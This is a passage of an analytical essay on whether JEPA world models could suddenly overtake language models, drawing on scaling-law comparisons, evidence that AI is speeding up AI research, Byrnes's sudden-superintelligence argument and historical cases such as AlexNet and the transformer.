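A late discovery makes the jump bigger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a method that would cut computation threefold today might cut it a hundredfold if someone found it later, when training runs were larger. In the invented example, the old method would need about 290 times as much computation to match the new one's result at 10¹².

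### Data centres that already exist

The gap in training computation between JEPAs and language models is large enough for such a jump. Training V-JEPA 2 took about 61,000 processor-hours, or about 2 × 10²² operations if each processor managed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, some 900 times as many. If the computation used to train JEPAs grew fourfold a year, it would take almost five years to reach GPT-4's scale. A data centre with 100,000 of the same processors could complete a training run of that size in about three weeks.

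The hardware would not need much adapting. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, like most language models, so it runs on the same chips and much of the same software. But most of the companies that already have the computing capacity sell language models and would have to divert some of it from paying customers.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Someone still has to find a JEPA recipe that justifies such a run, and AI systems could shorten the search. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

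The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for the conclusion. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

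Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally,

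rate of improvement ∝ √(research work × computation for experiments)

so the research work has to go 2² to 3², or four to nine times, as fast. Easy improvements also run out sooner at this pace, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more concrete figure, eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

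LeCun has said that world models may take a decade to mature. By the same formula, ten times the research work with no extra computation would speed up progress on JEPAs by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and shorten the decade to just over three years. If three of the ten years consisted of robot tests that have to run in real time, the total would be a little over five years.

This assumes that AI helps as much with JEPAs as with language models, which nobody has shown. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the task of inventing a configurator is much less well defined.

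The acceleration METR measured was in language models, the main competitor to JEPAs. If both improved twice as fast, JEPAs would be no more likely to win, but any overtaking would take half as long. The three years in the invented example would become 18 months, which is fast enough to count as sudden.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's cost module in 2023, expects a far more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that language models will never lead to superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which works on principles similar to the brain's, eventually will. He thinks this AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years and with at most 30 person-years of research, possibly even in a single training run.

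Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex consists of many similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brains as early farmers invented computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, so even a mediocre one can write a passable letter. A system that does not imitate has to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks such a system would look unimpressive for a long time, because whatever kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once researchers removed those obstacles, in his view, little would keep it from superintelligence.

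Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computation, about a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train it without a large data centre. This differs from the argument about data centres, in which the new method would overtake language models only at a very large scale and a few companies would control when that happened.

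Byrnes's essay never mentions LeCun or JEPAs, though LeCun's full design, like the one Byrnes describes, has a learned world model, built-in drives and learning during use. But a thousandth of GPT-4's computation is about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly what V-JEPA 2 has already used. If that is enough for human-level intelligence, V-JEPA 2 needs another idea rather than a larger training run.

A detailed comment under the essay disputes the speed of the overtaking. It argues that researchers would first find a weak, inefficient version of any new method, which would work earliest in a very large data centre. Researchers could also combine it with language models and imitation, which would spread the gains over a longer time. Language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet they took years to develop.

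The commenter also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. An earlier version of that program, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in roughly 25 hours of one training run. But the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers tuned the program for each scale. If computation grows fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. It could happen much faster with spare data centres, so the objection weakens Byrnes's case but does not refute it.

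Events since 2025 have counted against another part of the essay. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools comparable to search engines and programming software, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might resist effort for a long time even if its proof were simple. Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson reported, and language models seem to be helping AI research much more than a search engine does. This makes Byrnes's dismissal of language models less convincing, but it also means someone is more likely to find the simple core he describes soon, if it exists.

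Byrnes writes that the decisive method might look like a niche subject just before it takes off, perhaps with some profitable uses in robotics. That description fits AMI Labs quite well, but it also fits many research programmes that will never replace an established method, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that JEPAs are about to take off.

### How earlier methods took over

The standard example of a sudden change is AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet got 15.3% wrong and the next-best team 26.2%. The winning error rate had fallen by only about two percentage points in the previous year. Most teams in the 2013 contest used similar networks, so most of this field had replaced its old methods in about 12 months.

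AlexNet fits the argument about reused capacity well. It trained for less than a week on two graphics cards designed for video games, using an existing collection of photographs. But the method was already known. LeCun's convolutional networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, and in 2011 a network from Schmidhuber's laboratory beat people at recognizing traffic signs. Anyone who followed these results had at least a year's notice, though most computer vision researchers did not expect the change.

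The transformer replaced recurrent networks in research nearly as fast. In June 2017 researchers at Google reported that a transformer had scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, about two points above the best earlier systems. By the end of 2018 OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT had both been built on transformers. Products changed more slowly. Google Translate still used a recurrent network to generate the translated text in 2020, and ChatGPT came out five years after the 2017 paper.

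Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the transformer's advantage depends on scale. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time, on the same text and fitted a curve to each. The table shows how much more computation an LSTM needs to do as well as a transformer:

| Scale | Extra computation for the LSTM |
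|---|---|
| Small models, easy target | 7.9 times |
| Small models, harder target | 29 times |
| Large models of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 times |
| Large models of 2023 (extrapolated, early transformer design) | 352 times |

A researcher who tested only the smallest models would have seen a useful improvement and missed most of its eventual value. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used historical results instead of new experiments, put the transformer's advantage at between 3 and 46 times. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations are rough, since none of their models had more than 29 million parameters. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, their estimate of total progress up to 2023 moved from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

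Their fitted curves have the same form as the invented example:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the estimated part of the loss that no model can remove. The transformer's loss starts higher but falls faster with compute, and the curves cross near 10¹³ operations. A gaming card can do that many in about a second, and the fits begin only at 10¹⁶. The transformer was already ahead at every practical size, so it did not trail for years and then win through scale.

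Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse in small tests and better in large ones. The nearest case they study is the division of computation between a larger model and more data. Advice published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 seemed close to optimal at the sizes they tested but became wasteful at larger ones, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022. Small experiments had hidden the gain from this correction, which was a factor of 3.7 by 2023, but the gain came from a change in how developers trained transformers, not from an alternative to them.

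In each of these cases the new method did well in public tests as soon as researchers tried it seriously, and research changed within about two years. A sudden overtaking is therefore quite normal within a research field, but one without any earlier sign of success would be much more unusual. AlexNet and the transformer were easy to adopt because they performed tasks that researchers already worked on and could be compared on existing tests. A JEPA that replaced language models, however, would have to change both what the network predicts and how people get answers from it.

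### What JEPAs would need

To overtake language models suddenly, JEPAs would first have to improve faster than them as computation increases. A constant advantage would matter much less, because language models could make up for it as more computation became available. In the caption experiments of October 2026, next-token prediction needed 14 times as many tokens as a JEPA to reach the same agreement with an image encoder. If that advantage stayed constant, about two years of fourfold annual growth in computation would offset it. The measured gains for JEPAs cover too narrow a range of model sizes to show whether the advantage would grow.

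The comparison is also harder than the one between transformers and LSTMs, which predict the same tokens and have the same loss. Since a JEPA's loss depends on its own representations, researchers have to choose a task that both methods can do and measure success at several sizes. This need not take much computing, as Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight processors. A similar study of JEPAs on a task such as predicting the results of actions would be more informative than another result showing that a JEPA does better at a single size.

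Data are less of an obstacle to a very large run, at least for learning by watching. A developer that used 900 times as much computation as V-JEPA 2 and followed the Chinchilla rule of increasing model size and data equally would need about 30 times as much data, or some 30 million hours of video. YouTube's users upload more than that in two months, at the 500 hours a minute the company has reported. Much of this video is repetitive or of little use. The Chinchilla rule also comes from text, so the right amount of video could be quite different. Recordings that include actions are far scarcer.

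The new abilities would also have to transfer to work that people pay for, and this is the weakest part of the case for a sudden overtaking. According to TeamDay, AMI aims to build planning systems that are more reliable than agents based on language models and need less data. Current agents are weak in both respects, but an office agent also has to read contracts, write code and explain its decisions, and text JEPAs are still far from doing any of this. Even a very steep improvement in predicting video would leave language models with most of their present uses.

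Finally, rivals would have to be slow to copy the method. AMI's policy of publishing papers and code makes that unlikely, and OpenAI's first GPT appeared only a year after Google published the transformer. Forethought adds that a method that improves faster with scale becomes easier to notice as computation grows. If the transformer had first been invented in 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at that year's scale. Keeping the method secret would help AMI for a while, but other laboratories with large data centres would be well placed to find it themselves.

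Slow copying matters more to AMI than to LeCun's theory. If OpenAI copied a JEPA and found that it did better than GPT at most work, world models would have overtaken language models even though the leading company had not changed. The theory would fail only if the copied method became a minor part of a system that still got most of its ability from text.

### If language-model companies absorb the method

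That last possibility may be the most likely way for a successful JEPA to spread. A company that already has a strong language model has little reason to start over. It can add a JEPA term to the training loss, as in LLM-JEPA, or feed a video JEPA's representations to the language model, as some robot developers already do. If the addition helps, the company keeps it and releases the next version under the same name.

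Language models have absorbed large changes in this way before. Many now use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with cutting computation by a factor of 2, while two studies cited by Forethought put the factor at 7 and 20 for large training runs. Users saw somewhat better or cheaper chatbots. Reinforcement learning changed the models' abilities even more, and people still call them language models.

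From outside, absorption would look like ordinary progress. Earlier researchers had estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023. In a separate estimate, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The effect of these changes grew as companies used more computation, so the overall trend looked smooth. The gains from a JEPA term with a better slope could grow in the same way, and outsiders would be unable to say when the new method had taken over.

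Only the companies could measure how much of the improvement came from the JEPA, by training the same model without it, and they seldom publish such tests. The JEPA might account for a small part of the system's ability at first and, if its advantage grew with scale, for most of it later. World models would then have replaced language models inside products that kept their old names.

Established companies can easily adopt a new training loss, but LeCun's complete agent would be harder to adopt. An agent that plans by search, learns continuously and follows a separate cost module would need different software, different safety tests and probably different prices, because harder plans would take more computation. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would be slow to make all these changes. A new company would have a better chance of overtaking them if the advantage came from the whole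 agent rather than the loss.
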